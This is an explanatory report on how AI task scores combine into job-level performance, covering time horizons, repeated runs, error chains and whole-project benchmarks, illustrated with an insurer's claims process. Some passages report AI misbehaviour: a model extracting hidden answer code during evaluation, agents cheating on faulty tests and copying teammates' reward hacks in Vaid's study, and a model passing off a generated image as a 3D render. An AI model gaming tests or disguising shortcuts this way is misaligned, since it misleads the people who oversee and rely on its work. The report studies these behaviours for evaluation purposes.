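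A threshold can make differences between raters look larger or smaller. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, counted the occupations in which AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. The share of occupations that qualified was 68.7% when a language model rated each task against a general rubric, and 46.6% when a language model instead played a worker, broke each task into steps and estimated the time saved on each step.

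Taking restaurant reservations shows why the two methods give different results. The rubric gave an estimated time saving of 80% to 100%. The step-by-step method gave at most 25%, because a chatbot without a link to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or call people back. Neither method measured real workers, but the step-by-step method leaves a record that a restaurant manager could check.

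### Whether the weights matter

In studies of whole economies, the choice of task weights often makes little difference. Steele and Cruz recalculated scores from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2018), who had rated how suitable work activities were for machine learning. Occupation scores that weighted tasks by importance had a correlation of 0.986 with scores that counted every task equally. Eloundou and colleagues also found that weighting hardly affected their results.

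The insurer can't assume the same about its own work. Weights change an average only if they are related to the scores, meaning that the system does unusually well or badly on the important tasks. Across hundreds of occupations with around 20 tasks each, such differences may well cancel out. The occupation scores in the older study also fell within a narrow range, from 2.83 to 3.91 on a five-point scale. In claims handling, the system scores lowest on referral, which takes little time but can cause large losses. If the insurer gave referral half the total weight because missed fraud is expensive, and gave each of the other tasks a tenth, the mean would fall from 89% to 77.4%.

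A high correlation also shows that two methods rank the occupations similarly, but not that their scores for any one occupation are correct. An insurer deciding about a single system needs a correct score. O\*NET's importance ratings don't measure how much harm a mistake would cause. Pilots, for example, spend few working hours on emergency drills, but a high average score on routine tasks couldn't make up for failing them.

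### Time horizons

To combine task scores into one figure, the evaluator METR orders tasks by how long they take a person and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) called this length the 50% time horizon. They estimated it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the horizon of the leading models was doubling roughly every seven months.

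To calculate it, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or estimates a time if nobody has finished the task. Each AI system then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, with tasks from the same family counting for less so that a group of near-copies doesn't dominate. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that is equivalent to:

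chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is *h* × (¼)^(1/*β*). If two systems both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, one with a *β* of 1 has an 80% horizon of three hours, while one with a *β* of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work would find these systems very different.

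Because the curve's steepness can change, better results on easy tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. In March 2026 METR estimated this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When it refitted the curve as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Under the five simple rules, a better score on one task can never lower the total.

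The choice of tasks matters even more. METR says it often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on.

The human times are uncertain too. Of the 228 tasks in the current suite, 31 take a person at least eight hours, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those. The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

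A tenfold increase in task length does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the relation between task length and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

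Precise time horizons are no longer very informative for the strongest models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, in an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI systems need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

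A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, specifically someone new to the project, who would need longer than an experienced colleague. It doesn't mean that the system works alone for 12 hours, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the system can do any 12-hour task. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and length is a poor guide to success on freelance projects.

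METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. An insurer would need reliability closer to 99% for cover decisions. The insurer would learn more from its own scores on simple and complicated claims than from a horizon measured on software tasks.

### Success over repeated runs

An average success rate of 50% can describe a system that succeeds half the time on each task, or one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails the others. METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, fall between these two cases. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

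A measure called pass^k makes the difference visible. It is the chance that a system succeeds in all of *k* separate runs of the same item, averaged over the items. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on item *i* and there are *N* items:

pass^k = (*p*₁^*k* + *p*₂^*k* + … + *p*_N^*k*) ÷ *N*

With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary average. The table compares three systems that all average 50%. The middle row follows the GPT-5 pattern and assumes a 50% chance of success on each task with mixed results.

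| System | 1 run | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| A third always right, a third always wrong, a third mixed | 50% | 41.7% | 35.4% | 33.5% |
| Half always right, half always wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator never knows the true chance of success on an item and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If a system succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to pick four of them, and five of those include only successes, so the estimate for four runs is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average when there are few runs.

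METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the effect in a newer model. They include six public tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of them, never on one, and in 83% and 86% of runs on the other two. Those two rates would fit five successes in six runs and six in seven. The model's average over the six tasks is 78%, but with those run counts its pass^4 is only about 63%. Six tasks are far too few to rate the model, and METR singled these out because its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had trouble with them.

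The insurer will normally run each claim only once, so the ordinary average is still the right basis for predicting the number of errors. Repeated runs help the insurer decide what to do about those errors. Suppose the 90% score for assessing evidence comes from a system with an independent 10% chance of error on every run. Running each claim three times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. If the system instead always gets the same 10% of claims wrong, the majority answer will be wrong on those claims too.

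Inconsistency also matters for fairness. Two neighbours with the same damage and the same policy could get different decisions, and a claimant who resubmitted a refused claim might succeed the second time without any new evidence. To find out which problem it has, the insurer could run each of its evidence items five times. If the errors recur on the same claims, it should look for what those claims have in common, such as handwritten receipts, and send claims with that feature to a handler.

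## What happens when one task depends on another

The insurer scored each task on its own test items. For example, an item for setting the amount included the correct decision on cover. On a live claim, the system would work from its own decision on cover, which is sometimes wrong. So the insurer also needs to know how often the system gets every step of a claim right, and what happens to a claim after the first mistake.

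### How errors add up

If a system has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right and failures are unrelated, it has a 36% chance of getting them all right, just as it would with a rubric of 20 criteria. On a real claim, failures are often related, since a badly photographed receipt can cause errors in both the assessment of the evidence and the amount.

An ordinary claim needs every task except referral. The system scores 0.99 on checking documents, 0.95 on cover, 0.90 on evidence, 0.92 on amounts and 0.98 on letters, and the product of these scores is 76%. As with all six tasks, the true rate has limits that hold however the failures are related, and counting errors shows where those limits come from. In 100 claims, the system makes one, five, ten, eight and two errors on these tasks respectively, or 26 in all.

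- If every error falls on a different claim, 26 claims contain an error and 74 are right throughout.
- If the errors overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the ten claims where the system misjudged the evidence, and 90 are right throughout.

The true rate can therefore lie anywhere from 74% to 90%. If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the failure rates of the steps, the general rule is:

1 − (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₙ) ≤ share of claims right throughout ≤ 1 − (the largest *f*)

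If the failure rates add up to 1 or more, the lower limit is zero. The product is close to the lower limit here because errors are rare, and rare errors seldom coincide by chance. For 20 steps at 95% each, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, so an evaluator can learn almost nothing about a long chain from separate scores without also knowing how its failures are related.

In 10,000 ordinary claims, the system would make 2,600 errors however they were distributed, but those errors could affect anywhere from 1,000 to 2,600 claimants. To estimate how many claims would be free of errors, the insurer could run 200 old claims through all five steps and count those that are right at every step. If 152 are, the error-free rate is 76%, with a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 82%.

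### A constant rate of failure

The same multiplication can be applied to time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element. The agent's 50% time horizon, *h*, is then its half-life. For a task that takes a person time *t*:

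chance of success = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

The agent's success rate is 50% on tasks one half-life long, 25% at two half-lives and 12.5% at three. If the half-life is *h*, the agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *h* × ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5). For 90% reliability, that task length is about 15% of the half-life, and for 99% it is about 1.4%.

If a long task consists of many small steps, the agent must get all of them right, and failures are independent, then its chance of completing the task is the product of its chances of completing each step. An agent that can do a day's work may therefore be unable to do two days' work. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday has only a 25% chance of completing both.

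Ord found that a curve with a constant failure rate fitted METR's 2025 data on AI systems about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It fitted people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would halve with each additional hour and a half, falling to 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the rate at each doubling of length, which understates the gap.) People may be better at recovering from mistakes, or the human data may mix people of different ability.

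By February 2026 Ord had abandoned the constant rate for AI agents as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 this is the original model. With *k* below 1, the success rate falls more slowly on long tasks and faster on short ones. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a half-life of 12 hours, the two versions give quite different answers about reliable work:

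| Required success rate | Longest task, constant rate (*k* = 1) | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

The original model therefore seems too optimistic about short tasks and too pessimistic about long ones. The revised model is not well established either. METR's curve fits slightly better than the revised model, and Ord notes that its task length for 99% success is 20 times as long.

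### Whether agents fail less as they go on

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish that an agent becomes safer the longer it works, even if *k* is below 1, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Average success is 38% on four-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, success on eight-hour tasks would be 15% (the square of the four-hour rate), but the average is 25%. Nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks, so the curve flattens even though the failure rate never changes within any task.

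Repeated runs of the same task show whether an agent fails on particular tasks or at random. When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the failure rate falls during a task, and for several leading models they suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

Zhao tested a similar assumption directly, with chains of small sums in which each answer fed into the next. The first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those steps right in 87% of runs (697 of 800) when the problem ended there, but in only 72% (573 of 800) when it continued to step 48. For a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the problem grew to 96 steps.

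The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the loss in accuracy, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). Accuracy also fell by 3.6 points on a version where no step used the previous answer, so dependence between the steps was not the only cause. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to about its level on short problems.

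These were small models doing arithmetic, and stronger agents on office work may lose less. Still, the finding undermines the bounds of 74% and 90%, which assume that each step is as reliable within a claim as it was in its own test. If the insurer tested the cover check with three pages of documents and a live file has 80, the true rate could be below 74%. The insurer should test each step with the whole file included. If accuracy drops, a handler could confirm the date of loss and the policy version halfway through, and the system could start afresh from there.

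### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

An early error can also spoil later steps that the system would otherwise get right. The insurer's system sets the right amount 92% of the time when it has the right documents, cover decision and assessment of the evidence. If every earlier error leads to a wrong amount, and failures are otherwise independent, the amount will be right on only 78% of claims (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92). The insurer can measure the effect of earlier errors by running the same claims twice, once with correct inputs and once with the system's own earlier output.

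In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the facts and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

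Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. As they inserted more wrong answers, accuracy on that turn fell, and larger models were no less susceptible. This is likely because language models learn to continue text consistently with what came before, so earlier errors make further errors more likely.

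Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading models now reason first, so the problem may be smaller than it was in 2025. For models that don't reason, removing the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem. But reasoning doesn't prevent every loss on long work, since both of Zhao's models reasoned and still had losses.

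If the insurer runs 50 claims in one session, an error on the third could make errors on the next 47 more likely, leaving fewer claims free of errors. Starting a new session for each claim would limit any further errors to the claim where the first one occurred, which would already be wrong.

### Checking and repair

Real work can also go better than the product of its task scores, because people and systems can notice and correct mistakes. For example, a claims handler may discover while writing the letter that the pipe burst before the policy began, and then correct the mistake made in an earlier step.

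A check after each step can make a large difference. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors at every step and the system then puts them right. A step that used to succeed 95% of the time now succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing 20 such steps rises from 36% to 82%. Sinha and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps a system can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes, assuming a constant success rate *p* at each step:

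number of steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, the chance of completing a chain of tasks falls to about half after 14 steps when each step succeeds 95% of the time, after 69 steps at 99%, and after 693 at 99.9%. A small gain in per-task reliability can therefore matter a great deal in a long chain.

For the five claims steps, the same checker would raise the product from 76% to 95%. A single check at the end that caught and repaired 80% of the faulty claims would also give 95%. The final check interrupts the work less often, but the system may have to redo a whole claim because of an error in its first step, and a wrong date may be hard to spot in a finished letter. The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If a second copy of the same model does the checking, it may miss the same errors as the first.

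### One weak part

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer set out a theory of work in which a failure anywhere spoils the product, because the qualities of the separate parts multiply. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes Autor on what this means for automation: if a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

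In the claims example, raising the score for evidence from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the product for the five steps by 4.2 percentage points, from 76.3% to 80.6%. If the system got cover right only half the time, the same improvement would add 2.2 points, because many claims with correctly assessed evidence would still fail on cover.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add the worker's time to this theory. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a handler spends half an hour checking documents and half an hour assessing evidence, and gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. The handler gets both right on 72% of claims. If an AI system takes over the documents, the handler can spend the whole hour on the evidence. If the handler then assesses the evidence correctly 90% of the time, both tasks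 are done correctly on 76.5% of claims, even if the AI system checks documents correctly only 85% of the time.

An evaluator who compared the system with the handler one task at a time would have rejected the system. But the gain depends on the handler having that extra half-hour, and an employer might fill it with more claims. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure scores will overstate how many workers AI displaces, because they add up tasks as if they were independent.

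The O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole result, doesn't fit every job. A clumsy letter doesn't make a correct payment wrong, and the insurer can send a better letter the next day. Multiplying all five scores would penalize a clumsy letter as heavily as a wrong payment. The insurer should multiply only the scores for steps where a failure would make the claim unusable, and report the others separately.

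### Why the order of tasks matters

Even with the same tasks and the same scores, the benefit of using AI can depend on the order of the work. In Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm can give AI several consecutive steps and have a person check only the last one. The researchers call such a run of steps a chain. A longer chain saves checks but is more likely to fail, and after a failure the AI has to start the chain again. The expected human time is:

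time to check the last step ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Here *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the AI's chances of success on the steps in the chain. One of the paper's examples has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. The table applies that example's numbers to a claim, with times in minutes.

| Step | Handler's time without AI | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the details from the form | 8 | 6 | 70% |
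| Find the right policy | 8 | 6 | 70% |
| Ring the claimant | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Judge the photographs | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |

On its own, no step is worth giving to AI. With AI, copying the details would take an average of 8.6 minutes of checking (6 ÷ 0.7), compared with 8 minutes by hand, and ringing the claimant would take 11.7 minutes instead of 6.

Suppose first that the handler copies the details, rings the claimant, finds the policy and then judges the photographs. The phone call separates the two steps that suit AI, and a chain that included the call would fail too often to be worthwhile. The handler therefore does everything, which takes 28 minutes.

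Now suppose the handler rings the claimant after the policy search. AI can copy the details and find the policy in one chain, which takes 6 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7), or 12.2 minutes of checking, instead of 16 minutes by hand. The other two steps take 12 minutes, so the total is 24.2 minutes. AI now does half the steps, although its score on each is the same as before.

The model's saving depends on the generous assumption that a 6-minute check of the policy search also reveals any mistake in the copied details. If checking both tasks took more than about 7.8 minutes, the chain would save nothing. If the handler checked only the policy and missed a wrong date, the chain would save time by letting errors through. The insurer should therefore measure how long handlers take to check a whole chain and how many planted errors they find.

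When checking is quick, giving AI a step that it usually gets wrong can even save time. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30% of the time, and a person could do that step faster. But giving it to a person would break the chain and add another stage to the work. All three steps take 15.6 units of time if AI does them, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever of AI or a person is faster at that step alone.

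Demirer and colleagues also looked for these patterns in real work. They combined ratings of what AI can do with records of what people use Claude for, and took the order of tasks partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model. Tasks done with AI were next to each other more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours were done with AI were more likely to be done with AI themselves. Workflows used AI less when the steps suited to it were scattered. These findings fit the theory, though neighbouring tasks may also share other things, such as software.

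### When agents see each other's work

Tasks can also affect one another when neither needs the other's result, because agents working in a team often share a record of each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions were to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified and not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

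Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had the same rule against cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. Labelling a cheat as accepted seems to act as permission, but agents can also learn a working method from the code itself. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it had already been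 accepted.

Cheating could also carry over to other work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% and 32%).

Vaid then placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

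Agents also cheated when they worked alone and had no example to copy. A sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

An agent's score when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how it behaves in a team. Suppose an insurer has several agents assessing evidence, and each can read the others' recent files. One of them approves a claim without the required photographs, and the payments software accepts it. In some test items, the insurer should put a file like that in the shared record and check whether the other agents still ask for the photographs.

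### Testing people and AI on linked tasks

In many deployments, a person works with the system throughout, and each affects what the other does next. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluations at Work*, tested people and a language model together on a financial valuation. They first divided the valuation into subtasks and recorded which had to come before others. Experts in the field then reviewed the list.

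After the participants finished, experts graded each subtask for completeness and quality. The researchers also labelled each message in the conversations by subtask and measured how much of the model's text and figures reached the final report. This let them see where the model's help had been useful, which a grade for the finished report would not show.

Reports that used more of the model's output were generally better. The benefit was smaller when the model's answers were incoherent, covered too many subtasks at once, or were too far from what the person already knew. Lepine and colleagues conclude that a model that volunteers new ideas may make the result worse. However, people chose how much of the output to use, so some of the difference may be due to who they were or which answers they received.

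The person's skill at the remaining tasks also matters. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a job in which workers give a task to a machine only when it is better at that task than they are. For example, a strong claims handler might assess the evidence correctly 90% of the time and set the right amount 95% of the time, while a weaker one does so 80% and 85% of the time. The strong handler gets both right on 85.5% of claims and the weaker one on 68%, a gap of 17.5 points. An AI system that assesses evidence correctly 90% of the time helps only the weaker handler and cuts the gap to 9 points. A system that is right 99% of the time helps both, but the gap is then 9.9 points, because the strong handler is more likely to set the right amount after the evidence has been assessed correctly.

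An insurer that tested the system only with its best handlers could misjudge how much it would help the others. The insurer could instead give handlers of varying skill the same 50 old claims, have them use the system for half, and grade every step as well as the final decision. It could also put a wrong date in a few of the system's results from early steps to see whether the handlers catch the error before the letter goes out.

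## How task scores compare with performance on whole jobs

The insurer can run complete claims through its own system, but it would benefit from knowing in advance how much worse AI systems tend to do on whole jobs than on separate tasks. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which a system has to complete a whole commissioned project and evaluators judge the result as a client would. Workplaces that already use AI provide some further evidence.

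### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. One project was to make a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. The professionals took an average of 29 hours per project and charged an average of $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

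Each AI system receives the client's brief and files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for nearly finished projects. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics first, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

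In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the systems, about 46% of the work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files, with some work failing in more than one way. One kind of failure was a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

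Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

The best rate has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's November launch of Claude Fable 5.2, which reached 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The table gives the best result at each date, with the number of projects worked out from the rate.

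| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scale AI's public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, doesn't include confidence intervals. The usual calculation gives 95% intervals of about 1% to 5% for October 2025 and 12% to 21% for July 2026, so the rise is too large to be due to chance.

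Better equipment probably explains some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor. It had also added a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the time limit and software had improved. Much of the later rise must therefore come from the models themselves or from the reviewing agent.

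### An automated judge that overstated progress

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set the judge's threshold to match people's verdicts on four older systems, whose combined acceptance rate was 3.3%, then used the same judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
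|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43 projects) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45 projects) |

The judge overstated the two models' success by factors of about 2.9 and 2.3. People accepted 15 of the GPT-5.5 projects, and the judge accepted at least 28 that people rejected.

One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The task was to produce realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model and then made an attractive picture with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software. The judge therefore tends to miss faults in the same kinds of work that the models do badly.

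The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. An insurer could use such a judge to compare two versions of its system, but not to estimate how many claims either version would get right. The judge was accurate on the older systems, so the insurer would have to check it against people's grades again whenever it changed the model.

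The same problem affects how much we can rely on the November figures. Hinchcliffe doesn't say whether people or software judged the work, and a judge with the July error could make a true rate of 15% appear to be 40%.

### Projects that take people longer

METR bases its time horizons on the assumption that work which takes people longer is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. If AI systems had a constant chance of failing in each hour of human work, a system that completed 16% of ten-hour projects would complete less than 3% of 20-hour ones.

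The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that human time is a poor guide to difficulty across such varied work. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while a model can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham looked at the ten public projects and thought the long ones mostly involved a lot of fiddly detail, which takes a person time but may not be what makes a project hard for AI.

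Success could still decline with length within each kind of work, but that decline could disappear from the total if the longer projects included more coding and the shorter ones more music. There were also few successes to divide among the groups, only 15 for GPT-5.5.

### Office work with messy files

Systems have done much better on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law that Mercor released in January 2026. In one task, the system has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. It is given a folder that contains information about the breach and articles about the law, but also files on another client and on privacy laws from outside Europe.

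By mid-February the best score was 30%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In late September Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Opus 5.5 at 73.5%, each with a margin of error of about five points. Mercor released a new version of the benchmark between those dates, so changes to the tasks may account for part of the increase.

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly design, 3D models, video and audio | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
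| Where the tasks came from | Past commissions | Experts, who revised them to be hard for AI |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the project needs | Relevant files among many irrelevant ones |
| Usual result | Media and design files | A written answer |
| Grading | People compare it with a professional's work | A language model checks it against a rubric |

Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on the benchmark of tasks and about 21.3% on the benchmark of whole projects. The two benchmarks differ in every row of the table, and nobody has tested the effect of changing one row at a time, so the gap in scores doesn't establish that AI can do tasks but not whole projects.

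### The kind of work and its wholeness

There is good evidence that the kind of work affects whether AI systems succeed. Every RLI project is a complete commission held to the same standard of acceptance, yet the early successes clustered in a few kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues observed that many failures occurred because systems couldn't check their own work, particularly in architecture, games and web development, where checking requires looking at the result and interacting with it. A model can check a report by rereading it, but to check a building design it has to judge from several views whether the windows are in the same place.

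The tools add to this disadvantage. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, a design program, don't run on the Linux desktop that some of the systems used, so those systems had to work with less capable substitutes. Others relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text.

Task length seems to explain less of the difference in scores. GDPval's tasks took professionals about seven hours on average, compared with two for APEX-Agents, yet the best systems scored much higher on GDPval in February 2026.

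To isolate the effect of wholeness, an evaluator can grade the same attempts twice, once for progress and once for full completion. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) did this in *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company with 175 tasks, its own internal websites and colleagues played by language models. Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. Half of the score depends on the share of points earned, and the other half is available only to an agent that passes every checkpoint:

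score = ½ × share of checkpoint points + ½ × (1 if the agent passes every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

In the 2025 results, the best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned an average of 48.3% of the checkpoint points per task. On the tasks it failed, it earned about a quarter of the points.

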